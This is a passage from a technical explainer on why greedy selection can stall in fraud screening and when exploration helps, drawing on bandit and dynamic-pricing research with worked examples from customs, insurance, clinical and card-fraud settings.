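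Extra observations can rule out some sets of rates that would be decoys on the fraud labels alone. If opening a consignment also turns up invoices for other goods, a decoy has to predict what those invoices contain as well as the fraud.

Yield can also stay low even if the estimates never settle. When the list of possible rates is infinite, greedy selection may move from one set of rates to another forever but choose the same inferior option each time. An office that checked only whether its model was still changing might conclude that it was still learning something useful.

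When there is no decoy, the success of greedy selection is little reason to prefer it. Slivkins and colleagues show that regret also grows slowly under any method that stops choosing an option once the data establish, with high confidence, what its rate is and that it is inferior.

### Prices that reveal nothing

Economists found the same kind of stall much earlier in pricing, where a seller learns about demand only at the prices it charges. They call it *incomplete learning*. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) traces it to a 1974 study by Michael Rothschild, which showed that a seller choosing from a few fixed prices may never find the best one, even with an optimal plan.

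Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand curves. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The product costs nothing to supply. The best price is 0.78 if the first curve is true and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50 per cent chance of a sale, so the customer's decision doesn't help to tell them apart.

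A greedy seller who gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds will charge 1. The customer's decision leaves that probability unchanged, so the seller charges 1 again. The seller loses about 8 per cent of the attainable profit if the first curve is true and about 6 per cent if the second is.

A seller can end up with this belief without starting with it. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are straight lines, the probability the seller assigns to the second curve can approach two-thirds but never cross it. By their formula, a seller who starts at 50–50 always ends up at two-thirds if the second curve is true, and does so half the time if the first is true.

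They also prove that the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers, provided the best price differs from the uninformative one. If the best price under the true curve were 1, the seller could remain unsure about demand forever and still earn as much as one who knew the curve.

In their simulations, greedy pricing lost the equivalent of 27 customers' ideal profit over the first 500 customers. Charging an experimental price of 0.50 whenever the probability came within 0.3 of two-thirds cut the loss to about four customers' profit over 2,000 customers. Another version avoided all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative price, and its loss levelled off at about seven customers' profit. Both fixes require the seller to know the uninformative price, which is easy to find with two candidate curves and much harder with many.

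Information can also diminish gradually. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study a response equal to θx plus noise, where the decision-maker sets x but does not know θ. In one example the true θ is 2.5 and the rule sets x to the current estimate minus 1. If the estimate drifts towards 1, x shrinks towards zero, so the response becomes almost pure noise and the estimate moves even less. In about 20 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1, which left x at 0 instead of the 1.5 that the true θ would give.

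Keskin and Zeevi prove that greedy selection stops learning with positive probability. They measure accumulated information by the sum of x² over all past choices. The estimate reaches the true value if that sum grows without limit, and gets stuck at the uninformative value if it does not.

With two unknowns, greedy selection can make wrong estimates almost certain. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, analyse outcomes of the form α + βx plus noise, such as sales that depend on an advertising choice x. In one example the choice costs x²/2, so a greedy firm sets x equal to its current estimate of β.

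Suppose α and β are both 1, but the firm believes α is 1.25 and β is 0.5. It sets x = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. True average sales are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the firm sees no sign of a mistake. After the cost of advertising, it earns 1.375 per period, but it could earn 1.5 by setting x = 1.

To learn the slope, the firm has to vary x. Each observation adds information in proportion to the squared distance between the new x and the average of past ones. An x close to that average adds little information and changes the estimate only slightly, so the next x is close to the average too. Kaji and colleagues prove that the slope estimate settles on a wrong value with probability one for almost every true pair of α and β that meets their conditions. The main conditions are that the choice responds smoothly to the firm's beliefs, and that it changes when the slope estimate changes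 in a way that cannot be checked against current results. The estimate goes wrong even though the firm's model has the right form and its updating is exact.

Planning ahead does not fix this if the firm values future income less than present income. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that an optimal plan also ends with a wrong estimate of the slope under similar conditions. In these cases, any plan with a positive chance of learning the slope completely gives up too much income to be optimal, so a wrong estimate does not prove that the selection rule is bad.

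Their pricing simulation suggests that such an error can have little effect on profit. The true slope of demand was −1, and income lost 40 per cent of its value for each period of delay. From two different starting beliefs, the median estimates after 1,000 periods were −1.57 and −0.66. If the seller then charges the price that looks best, and sales at that price match its prediction, the price is about 0.39 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, instead of the ideal 0.50. The seller loses about 5 per cent of profit in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

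The conclusion changes for a seller who cares only about average income over an endless future. That seller can experiment long enough to learn the slope without lowering the average, provided that the total cost of experimenting grows more slowly than the number of periods.

### An insurer that always investigates the top claim

Unlike a seller setting a price, a fraud team chooses which cases to investigate. Revelas and colleagues show in a model of insurance claims that a greedy fraud team can also get stuck on wrong estimates, even though it updates them correctly.

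Their updating formula, given earlier, stays correct because the selection rule drops out of it. Write s(x) for the probability that the selection rule picks a claim with features x, given the past data. The full update is

πᵢ₊₁(θ) = πᵢ(θ) × s(x) × p(y | x, θ) / [s(x) × p(y | x)]

The rule uses only past data, so s(x) is the same for every candidate θ and cancels out. Revelas and colleagues prove the same for maximum likelihood, which chooses the θ that makes the observed outcomes most probable. The argument would fail if investigators followed up tips missing from the data, because a claim's recorded features would then not fully account for its chance of being fraudulent.

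Correct updating does not guarantee a correct final answer. The posterior mean converges under any selection rule. Revelas and colleagues prove that it converges to the true weights if an infinite record of the investigated claims would be enough to determine those weights, but greedy selection may never produce such a record.

They illustrate this with claims that have two features, each between 0 and 1. The probability of fraud is

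1 / (1 + exp(−θ₁x₁ − θ₂x₂))

and both true weights are 1. The insurer starts with average weights of 2 and 1, and it can always find a claim with whatever features it wants. In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, greedy selection picked the claim (1, 1) every time, since that claim has the highest score whenever both estimated weights are positive.

The outcome for a claim at (1, 1) depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, so the insurer learns from the labels that the weights add up to 2, but not what each weight is. From this starting belief, the estimates should end up near 1.5 and 0.5, and in the simulation they did settle on wrong values.

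The wrong weights cost this insurer no money, because it would make the same choices if it knew the true weights. It investigates only the claim (1, 1), which is the most likely to be fraudulent, with a probability of 0.88.

With a different starting belief, the same kind of error would reduce the number of frauds found. Suppose the insurer began with average weights of 2 and −1. It would then pick claims at (1, 0), whose outcomes depend only on θ₁. Its estimate of θ₁ would approach the true value of 1, but θ₂ would stay at −1 if the initial beliefs about the two weights were independent. The weights 1 and −1 are a decoy because they give the correct chance of fraud at (1, 0). The insurer would go on investigating claims with a 0.73 chance of fraud when claims with a 0.88 chance were available, losing an average of 0.15 finds per investigation.

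Revelas and colleagues conjecture that the estimates will converge to the true values if the investigated claims vary enough. Their condition is that the average of the matrix xxᵀ over those claims approaches a fixed matrix that has an inverse. If every claim is (1, 1), the average is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which has no inverse. They suggest steps towards a proof but do not have one, mainly because each choice of claim depends on earlier outcomes and the usual theorems assume independent observations.

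### A randomised alternative

To get that variety, Revelas and colleagues propose picking claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. A claim at 0.8 is twice as likely to be picked as one at 0.4, and every claim with a predicted probability above zero has some chance of being picked. In the same simulation, this rule chose varied claims around (0.5, 0.5), and its estimates settled on the true weights. They have not proved that the rule always learns the true weights.

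They also did not show that the better estimates raised the yield, and in this example better estimates could not have raised it, because greedy selection was already picking the best possible claim. A claim at (0.5, 0.5) has a 0.73 chance of being fraudulent, so investigating such claims instead would find about 15 fewer frauds per 100 investigations.

The loss could be much larger where fraud is rare. Suppose a batch has ten suspicious claims, each with a 50 per cent chance of fraud, and 990 ordinary ones, each with a 1 per cent chance. The suspicious claims have a combined weight of 5 and the ordinary ones 9.9, so two-thirds of investigations would go to ordinary claims. The insurer would find about 0.17 frauds per investigation, compared with 0.5 under greedy selection. Proportional picking also gives the insurer no way to set the exploration share, which depends on how many low-risk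 claims are in the batch.

A second simulation compared the randomised rule with Thompson sampling. Claims had a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of fraud fell from 50 per cent at x = 0 to about 0.2 per cent at x = 1. At each step, 100 claims arrived and the insurer investigated one. Over 1,000 steps, repeated 50 times, the randomised rule learned the whole curve, even though its initial assumption was that risk *rose* with x. Thompson sampling soon learned the fraud rates of high-risk claims but continued to estimate those of low-risk claims poorly.

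This comparison is weaker evidence about the two selection rules than it seems, because they used different models. The randomised rule had the correct formula for the curve and only one unknown number to estimate, so every label improved its predictions for all claims. Thompson sampling divided the claims into 50 groups with a separate unknown rate for each. It can also use the one-number formula, and testing it that way would have separated the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the model.

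Better estimates of fraud among low-risk claims would also do little to improve yield, because they would not change which claims the insurer investigates. Thompson sampling's poor estimates for these claims are a drawback only for an insurer that wants to describe fraud across all claims.

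## When greedy selection is enough

Greedy selection doesn't always stall. It has earned high yields in tax audits and kept working on customs data from two countries. In the earlier examples where it stalled, the office kept making much the same choice. A port opened only footwear shipments, and an insurer investigated identical claims. Revelas and colleagues restored variety by picking claims partly at random, but lost some finds by doing so. An office whose cases already differ enough may get that variety without giving up any yield.

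### Variety that comes with the cases

Suppose a clinic chooses between two drugs for each patient. It records whether the patient is old or young and whether the patient smokes, codes each feature as 1 or −1, and sees all four kinds of patient equally often. Each drug's average benefit is w₁ × age + w₂ × smoking, with its own unknown weights. The clinic always prescribes the drug it currently estimates will benefit the patient more.

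Reversing both features reverses the predicted difference between the drugs. If the clinic predicts that the first drug is better for old smokers, it also predicts that the second is better for young non-smokers. Its predictions for old non-smokers and young smokers are opposite in the same way. Ties aside, each drug therefore goes to one kind of patient from each pair, however wrong the estimates are. If the first drug goes to all old patients, for example, the smokers' outcomes reveal w₁ + w₂ and the non-smokers' outcomes reveal w₁ − w₂. Together these give both weights, so the clinic corrects its estimates without ever prescribing a drug it believes to be worse.

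Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the general condition *covariate diversity*, a covariate being a feature. Let X be the list of features of a random case. The condition holds if there is a positive constant λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀

The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} is 1 when Xᵀu ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. With two options, u is the difference between their estimated weights, so the term keeps only the cases that would go to the first option. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much data those cases supply about the combination of weights they cover least. If it is above zero, they supply some data about every combination. The condition must hold for every u because the office may start from any wrong estimate. At the clinic, λ₀ is ½.

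For two options, Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected regret of greedy selection after T cases is at most a constant times log T. No rule can achieve slower growth in general. Besides covariate diversity, the theorem assumes the following:

- Cases arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and each option's payoff is linear in the features, plus noise that rarely takes extreme values.
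- The features and weights are bounded.
- Near-ties are rare. The chance that the two options' expected payoffs differ by more than zero but no more than κ is at most a constant times κ. Without this *margin condition*, regret can grow as fast as √T.

The proof first shows that each option receives at least a fixed share of the cases, and that these cases are varied. The errors in the estimated weights then shrink roughly like 1/√t after t cases. A small error changes the choice only when the options are nearly tied, and the resulting loss is small, so the expected loss on case t is about 1/t. Over T cases, these losses add up to about log T. Bastani and colleagues prove the same rate for yes-or-no outcomes under a logistic model.

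Without covariate diversity, or with more than two options, greedy selection is only guaranteed to succeed with some probability. That guaranteed probability rises with more initial labels and falls with more noise or more options.

### Random variation in the features

The clinic example requires each drug to look better for some patients. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement, so the same option may be best every time. In its model, all options share one set of weights and each option has its own features, as when an officer picks one consignment out of several. The model adds a small random amount to every feature.

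They study a greedy rule that updates its estimates after every Y choices. Take any other rule, and let R(T) be its regret on a given problem after T choices, averaged over a prior for the weights. The greedy rule's regret on that problem is then at most about

Y × R(T/Y)

For example, if the other rule's regret grows like √T, greedy selection's regret is at most √Y times as large. The proof shows that each greedy batch contains enough information to imitate one step of the other rule. If the greedy rule has chosen cases with features x₁ and x₂, the average of their outcomes, plus a little noise, behaves like the outcome of a case halfway between them.

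Kannan and colleagues had earlier shown that greedy regret grows no faster than about √T when the random amounts are independent across options. Raghavan and colleagues lower this bound to about T^(1/3) for a small number of options, again averaged over a prior. If all options receive the same random amount, no rule can do better than about √T in the worst case. The guarantees also weaken as the random amounts shrink, because Y has to grow in inverse proportion to their variance.

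This kind of variation would help the insurer that began with weights of 2 and −1 and got stuck on claims at exactly (1, 0), where the second feature has no effect. If it chose from 100 random claims each time, its top claim would be near (1, 0), with a second feature of about 0.09 on average. The insurer would eventually learn from these claims that the second feature raises the risk, but slowly, because that feature's variance among the chosen claims is only about a fifteenth of its variance among all claims.

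In customs, declared prices and weights vary in this way, but commodity codes don't, because they are separate categories with no gradual change from, for example, footwear to solar panels.

Randomness in the selection rule can have the same effect. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies a rule that has no exploration bonus but is penalised for moving away from a randomised reference rule. A strong penalty keeps the choices random enough to explore, but this exploration fades as the penalty weakens and the choices become more concentrated. An inspection office that used such a rule would still spend part of its budget on cases below the top of its list.

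### Many options that are nearly as good as the best

Greedy selection can also do well when there are many good options, because it can wrongly drop some and still keep one. Suppose an office can always fall back on an option that succeeds half the time. It tries a new option once and continues with it as long as more than half of its trials have succeeded. If the new option's true success rate is 90 per cent, the office has an 80 per cent chance of never dropping it. With three such options, the chance of dropping all of them is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

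Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, analyse problems with T choices and at least √T options. With that many options, an upper-confidence rule that tries every one uses too many choices on trials. For yes-or-no payoffs, they prove that picking about √T options at random, trying each once and then selecting greedily among them is close to optimal. With 10,000 choices, that means about 100 options. In their simulations, greedy selection from a random subset beat upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, even when those rules also worked from a subset.

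The proof assumes a steady supply of options with success rates close to 100 per cent, but few groups of goods have such high rates. Suppose instead that inspections find fraud 5 per cent of the time in the fallback group and 9 per cent of the time in each new group. Greedy selection then has only about a 7 per cent chance of never dropping a given new group, mostly because the first inspection usually finds no fraud. The port would need about 70 new groups, instead of three, to reduce the chance of dropping them all to 0.8 per cent.

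Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a bound that requires no prior for the rates:

regret ≤ T × exp(−Nε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + ΣΔₖ

K is the number of options, N is the number within ε of the best, and Δₖ is how far option k falls short of the best. The first term reflects the risk of losing all the near-best options, so it shrinks as N grows. The bound is loose. For 100,000 choices among 1,000 options with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound is about 92,000 even at the most favourable ε, while choosing at random would lose only 50,000. The practical case for greedy selection with many options therefore rests more on simulations. In simulations by Jedor and colleagues, greedy selection did better than an upper-confidence rule when there were many options and few choices, and worse when there was enough time to learn about every option.

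### Where screening breaks the conditions

Most screening models include a constant feature, equal to 1 for every case, whose weight sets the baseline rate. Bastani and colleagues point out that this violates covariate diversity. Let X = (1, z), with z between −1 and 1, and take u = (−2, 1). Then Xᵀu = z − 2, which is at most −1, so no case is selected. The matrix in the condition is therefore all zeros, and so are its eigenvalues. An office whose estimated weights equaled u would let every case through and get no labels to correct its estimates.

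An office that must spend a fixed budget cannot reject every case in this way, but the cases it inspects may still be nearly identical. Suppose a port opens the top 2 per cent of its declarations, and fraud depends on a single feature z, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true fraud rate falls in a straight line from 15 per cent at z = −1 to 5 per cent at z = 1. Because of an unlucky early sample, the port believes the rate at z = −1 is only 3 per cent, so it opens only declarations with z above 0.96.

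The port soon knows the rate near z = 1, but the cases it inspects vary too little in z to show the slope. It would need about 580,000 labels from such cases to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.025, which would take more than 110 years at 100 inspections a week. About 425 random inspections would give the same precision. In principle, the port would eventually learn the slope and select better cases under greedy selection, because z varies slightly among the inspected cases, but until then it finds about 5 frauds a week instead of 15.

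Small inspection rates also weaken the theorem where it does apply. If an office scales the features so that no case's feature vector is longer than 1, covariate diversity implies that the office always selects at least a share λ₀ of its cases. For an office that inspects 2 per cent of cases, λ₀ is therefore at most 0.02, and the factor 128/λ₀² in the constant in front of log T is at least 320,000. Jedor and colleagues doubt that the diversity condition holds in many practical settings.

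Greedy selection fails in a different way when features vary in too few dimensions. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a linear model with shared weights has no decoys if each option's features can vary, even slightly, in every dimension of the model, independently of the other options' features. They also show how a decoy can arise when one feature belongs to a single option. In customs, such a feature could be the commodity code of a new product. If its true weight is 1 and the model starts with −1, the office never opens the product. All other goods have a zero for that feature, so opening them never corrects the weight, however varied they are.

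Flexible models are worse in this respect. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if the office assumes only that similar cases have similar rates, almost all problems still have decoys when every case has its own features, because a label provides little information about distant cases. They conclude that greedy selection appears to need both varied cases and a model with a fixed form, such as a straight line, so that labels from one region improve predictions in the others. Large decision-tree models and neural networks may predict fraud better than a straight line, but they give the office less reason to assume that it can learn about the remaining cases from the ones it inspects.

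### Greedy-First

An office that doesn't know whether its cases are varied enough can start with greedy selection and watch for signs that it is failing. Bastani and colleagues' method for this is called *Greedy-First*.

1. Choose greedily for the first t₀ cases.
2. For each option, add up xxᵀ over all the cases that received it, and find the smallest eigenvalue of the total.
3. At case t, compare the lowest of these eigenvalues with λ₀t/4. If it is at least that large, choose greedily again and repeat the test after the next case.
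4. If it is smaller, switch permanently to a rule that explores deliberately.

If λ₀ is unknown, the office can estimate it at t₀ by dividing the lowest eigenvalue by 2t₀. The method then switches when the lowest eigenvalue per case falls below an eighth of its value at t₀. If the explorer's own assumptions hold, regret grows only logarithmically, with or without covariate diversity. With two options and covariate diversity, the method is very unlikely ever to switch.

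The test can react slowly because it uses all the data since the start. If t₀ is 1,000 and the cases stop varying at that point, the eigenvalue stays the same, and the test fails only after case 8,000.

Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 problems with two options, three features and 10,000 cases each. With covariate diversity, greedy selection had the lowest regret and Greedy-First never switched away from it. When they added a constant feature, greedy selection did very badly on average and Greedy-First did best. Greedy-First switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs, or 139 in a version where the competing rules had wrong prior information. Greedy selection worked in most runs, but its regret in the others was high enough to raise its average sharply.

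Greedy-First was also tested on medical records. Greedy selection matched or beat the other rules on two datasets and got stuck on a third. The fourth concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, where a high dose was best for very few patients. Greedy selection never prescribed the high dose, yet had the lowest regret over the patients in the data. Greedy-First detected the missing labels, switched to exploring and did worse. The exploring rules would have overtaken greedy selection with more patients, and they would also have done better if mistakes on high-dose patients had counted for more than other mistakes. A rare type of fraud that involves large sums is closer to the case where some mistakes count for more.

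Greedy-First always switches when some option is best for nobody. Many kinds of goods are never worth opening, so a port that treated each kind as an option would soon fail the test. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker can then either explore the neglected option or drop it. The test shows where labels are missing, but the office still has to judge whether they are worth collecting.

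### The comparison on 524 datasets

The largest test of greedy selection is *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2021), which used 524 datasets with a known correct answer for every example. In 516 of them, the task was to pick the one correct class, and the subjects ranged from medicine and gene expression to text and sensor readings. Five allowed several correct classes, and three had costs that varied with the mistake. The researchers showed each rule an example's features, let it choose a class and revealed only the cost of that choice.

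The table covers the 322 datasets not used for tuning. It gives greedy selection's wins minus its losses against other rules, counting only statistically significant differences, under two ways of coding a right and a wrong answer.

| Greedy selection against | Right −1, wrong 0 | Right 0, wrong 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB, a confidence-bound rule | −9 | −62 |
| Cover-NU, which mixes several different policies | +11 | −17 |
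| An approximation to Thompson sampling | +48 | +38 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +53 | +51 |

Bietti and colleagues found the first coding to be the better choice overall, and under it they rank greedy selection a close second to RegCB. Bastani and colleagues, citing an early version of the study, say greedy selection beat a wide range of rules on more than 400 datasets. In the published version, the margins are much narrower, and many comparisons showed no significant difference.

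The feedback was also far more informative than in screening. Of the 516 single-answer datasets, 402 had only two classes, so a wrong answer revealed the right one. With this kind of feedback, a bank could let every transaction through and still find out about each fraud it missed, whereas a customs office that lets a container through learns nothing. On the 83 datasets with three or more classes, where a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one, greedy selection was 4 behind Cover-NU instead of 11 ahead. It was still 18 ahead of epsilon-greedy, so the two-class datasets don't fully explain its success.

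The study also scored rules by their average cost over all examples, not by their yield from a small inspection budget. By that measure, a rule that calls everything genuine is right 99.8 per cent of the time if 0.2 per cent of cases are fraudulent. About 70 per cent of the single-answer datasets had no more than 1,000 examples, which would include about two frauds per 1,000 at that rate. The study shuffled the examples and revealed each cost immediately, so the results don't cover drift or delayed labels.

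### What an office can check in its own records

An office has the features of every case, including those it never inspected, so it can compare the cases it inspects with all arrivals. It can put the features on a common scale, compute the average of xxᵀ for each group over the last few months, and compare the smallest eigenvalues of the two matrices. A much smaller value for the inspected cases shows that they lack variety, and its eigenvector gives the combination of features about which the labels provide the least information. Using only recent data avoids the delay in Greedy-First.

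It can also count recent labels for each kind of case. If a kind of case has none, the model's score for it rests on old data or on assumptions about similar cases. This check is more useful than the eigenvalue for a decision-tree model, whose predictions do not depend on a fixed list of weights.

A third check, which follows the theory more closely, is to see what other plausible models would select. The office can refit its model on many random resamples of its labels and make an inspection list from each version. If every list covers varied cases, the model will probably keep learning under greedy selection. But resampling alone can miss the worst gaps. The port with four clean consignments of solar panels would get a fraud rate of zero for panels in every resample. Adding an imaginary fraud or two to each sparsely labelled group, much as pseudo-label optimism does, lets some of the refitted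 models select that group.

Failing these checks doesn't mean exploration will be worthwhile. The office still has to compare the finds it would lose by exploring with the number of later inspections that the labels could improve, and the warfarin data show that ignoring a rare option can be the better choice for a while. Records from greedy selection also can't reliably show what a different rule would have earned. When Bietti and colleagues used the records from each rule to estimate the performance of random choice, those from greedy selection gave poor estimates, while those from epsilon-greedy gave much better ones, especially on the larger datasets.

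## Changing patterns and how much to explore

Most of the results so far assume that true rates stay fixed. An office can then explore less and less, because old labels stay valid and a group it has ruled out stays unprofitable. When rates drift, labels become less useful as they age, and new kinds of fraud appear among goods that officers have stopped opening, so the office has to keep exploring for as long as it inspects.

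Suppose a port estimates the fraud rate for toys at 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, from about 120 labels. Officers then stop opening toys, and the true rate moves up or down at random by about two points a week. After 25 weeks the estimate's standard deviation has grown to about ten points, about the same as for an estimate from five fresh labels.

Some methods deliberately give less weight to old labels. *QueryMarket* (2026), which studies how to buy labels for a changing stream of data, uses *exponential forgetting*, which shrinks each label's weight by a constant factor each period. With a factor of 0.98 a week, a year-old label counts about a third as much as a new one, and all past labels together never count for more than 50 weeks' worth of new ones. This keeps a model current where labels keep arriving, but only makes it less certain where none arrive.

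Greedy selection can miss drift. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) distinguishes global drift, which changes the outcomes of all cases, from local drift, which changes the outcomes of only some. A port that opens only footwear will find more fraud if fraud becomes more common in every kind of goods, but its labels won't change if fraud becomes more common only in toys.

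### The customs experiments

Kim and colleagues had records from three African countries that inspected nearly all their imports but plan to inspect less. Country M supplied 0.42 million declarations from 2013 to 2016, of which 1.6 per cent were fraudulent. Country N supplied 1.93 million from 2013 to 2017 (4.1 per cent fraudulent), and country T supplied 4.17 million from 2015 to 2019 (8.2 per cent fraudulent).

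Nearly every item had a label, so the researchers could hide the labels and reveal them only for items selected for inspection. The simulated office began with one month of labelled declarations, then repeated a weekly cycle of scoring, inspecting and retraining. Its inspection rate started at 100 per cent and fell by ten percentage points a week to 10 per cent, where it stayed for the remaining years.

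The greedy rule used DATE, a model that combines decision trees with a neural network, and picked the items with the highest fraud scores. The researchers compared this rule with mixtures that gave 90 per cent of inspections to DATE and 10 per cent to an exploring rule. The simplest exploring rule picked items at random.

The more elaborate ones started from gradient-embedding selection, which favours cases whose labels would change the network a lot and differ from one another. One version, bATE, also multiplies each item's gradient by

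(1 − 1.8 × |p − 0.5|) × log(predicted revenue)

where p is the predicted probability of fraud. At equal predicted revenue, an item with p = 0.5 gets a multiplier about five times as large as one with p = 0.95. Another version, gATE, uses bATE while the model does well on recent data and picks at random when it does badly.

The researchers measured *normalised revenue*, the extra duty collected divided by the most that the same number of inspections could have yielded. The table gives 13-week averages. "Best" means the highest result among bATE, gATE and the original gradient method.

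| Country | Greedy | 90% greedy, 10% random | 90% greedy, 10% best elaborate rule | Random alone | Best elaborate rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.596 | 0.615 | 0.618 | 0.079 | 0.382 |
| N | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.100 | 0.521 |
| T | 0.156 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.111 | 0.495 |

In country T, choosing a tenth of the inspected items at random more than tripled revenue, but it made little difference in M and N. Within the mixture, exploring with an elaborate rule instead of at random improved results by less than 2 per cent, and Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple rule. Exploration alone did much worse than any mixture, although in T the best elaborate rule on its own still collected three times as much as greedy selection.

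A breakdown of the inspected items in country T shows where the gain came from.

| Who chose the items | Items | Importers | Fraud rate | Average extra duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy part of the mixture only | 216,935 | 7,547 | 36.4% | $1,882 |
| Greedy part of the mixture and greedy selection | 152,914 | 1,216 | 21.7% | $782 |
| Greedy selection only | 255,221 | 785 | 5.9% | $138 |
| Exploring part of the mixture only | 38,286 | 8,509 | 5.8% | $180 |

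The items that only greedy selection chose had a fraud rate below the country's average of 8.2 per cent, so the model did worse than chance on them. The exploratory inspections themselves raised only about $7 million, but they covered more than 8,000 importers. The model trained on their labels helped bring the mixture's total to about $535 million, compared with $155 million for greedy selection.

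One importer in the data made 59 shipments between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent. The simulated officers inspected none of the 59. An exploratory inspection of a $478 item then found a fraud worth $71 in duty. Over the next eight months, the greedy part of the mixture caught the same importer twice more, for $774 and $2,387.

### What the simulations can show

Because inspection was nearly complete in the customs data, the researchers could look up the true result of any choice. Most fraud data don't allow this. Revelas and colleagues note that a fair comparison of selection rules on real insurance claims would need a sample that investigators had chosen at random. In country T, both rules used the same model and the same declarations, so the difference in revenue came from the selection rule.

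It is less certain that drift caused greedy selection to fail there. Kim and colleagues think it did, because revenue fell even as the training data grew. They also show that trade changed. Two countries were the main suppliers of goods with tariff codes beginning with 620 in 2015, but a third replaced them within a few years. However, greedy selection inspected only 1,392 importers in the whole run, and a decoy could have kept it stuck on a narrow group even if nothing had changed. The broad labels from the first weeks make that less likely. A run with shuffled dates would help settle the question, since shuffling removes drift and leaves everything else in place.

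Exploration sacrificed little revenue because the inspection rate was high. At 10 per cent, officers in all three countries could on average have opened every fraudulent item and had inspections left over. In country M, at most about one inspection in six could find a fraud, so most items at the bottom of the greedy list were not fraudulent, and replacing them with random items lost little revenue. An office that opens only 1 or 2 per cent of its goods gives up more revenue for each exploratory inspection.

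The benefits of exploration also take time to appear. On an artificial dataset that covered only one year, greedy selection reached 0.303, while the mixtures reached between 0.287 and 0.292.

The simulation used declarations filed when officers opened nearly everything, so the importers never reacted to the rules. In live use, some would probably cheat more, or differently, if nine items in ten went through unopened. Kim and colleagues took up the problem after a live pilot of DATE, in which they found that drift could ruin the model's performance.

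### Setting the share automatically

The 10 per cent exploration share was a guess. After 120 weeks, the best share was 1 per cent in country M and 30 per cent in country T. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called ADAPT that sets a new share each week. ADAPT can raise or lower the share, unlike Greedy-First, which switches to exploring permanently.

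1. List 21 possible shares, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points.
2. Convert each declaration into 16 numbers, and compare the new declarations with those of the past four weeks. The measure is the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one set of points into the other, as if both were piles of earth. Dividing it by its upper limit gives a drift score between 0 and 1.
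3. Keep only the shares within 0.25 of the drift score. A score of 0.30 leaves shares from 5 to 55 per cent.
4. Draw one of these at random, with higher chances for shares that have done well before, and inspect accordingly.
5. Compare the week's precision, the fraction of inspections that found fraud, with a running average that favours recent weeks. Raise or lower the chances of the chosen share to match.

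Mai and colleagues tested ADAPT on the same three countries and a fourth, C, with random exploration and a standard decision-tree model. They inspected 10 per cent of goods, but only 2 per cent in M, where 10 per cent made the task too easy. The table shows normalised revenue over the last six months. The researchers picked the best fixed share in hindsight, which a real office could not do.

| Country | Greedy | Best fixed share | Revenue at that share | ADAPT |
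|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.288 | 20% | 0.377 | 0.366 |
| T | 0.109 | 10% | 0.644 | 0.565 |
| M | 0.966 | 0% | 0.966 | 0.886 |
| N | 0.776 | 0% | 0.776 | 0.750 |

ADAPT prevented the collapse in T without any tuning for that country, and it collected 13.2 per cent of the available revenue from new importers there, compared with 1.1 per cent for greedy selection. It lost 8 per cent in M and 3 per cent in N, where greedy selection worked best. An office that doesn't know whether its country is more like T or like M and N might accept those losses as insurance against a collapse.

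Much of the shortfall probably arises because ADAPT uses the drift score directly to guide its choice of share, although the two have no common scale. In country T the score was around 0.3, so ADAPT chose among shares centred on 30 per cent, while the best fixed share was 10 per cent. In M the score was about 0.15, and ADAPT could choose any share up to 40 per cent, although zero was best.

The score also measures change in what declarations look like, not in which ones are fraudulent. An influx of honestly declared new products raises it, but a familiar importer who starts to cheat may not. Countries C and N both ended up with scores of about 0.2, yet exploration helped in one and hurt in the other. Within country T, greedy selection tended to earn less revenue in weeks with a higher score (a correlation of −0.55), but the link was weaker in C (−0.23).

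The performance signal has a different weakness, which also affected CAFDA, the method that reweights rules by the frauds they find. A large exploration share lowers precision in the week the office uses it, but the benefit comes later, and ADAPT credits that benefit to whichever share it has drawn by then. Each share also gets few trials, about a dozen on average if 21 shares are spread over 250 weeks. When Mai and colleagues removed the drift score and relied on performance alone, revenue over the whole run fell in all four countries. Removing the performance signal had much less effect in C, N and T, but reduced revenue in M by about a sixth.

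### Card fraud

*Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* (Soemers, Brys and colleagues, 2018) treats card investigations as a contextual bandit. A bank's experts can check perhaps 100 transactions a day, and each check earns the transaction's amount if it is fraudulent and nothing otherwise. Cardholders usually report the remaining frauds within about a week, so exploration brings labels sooner, unlike in customs, where those labels would otherwise never arrive.

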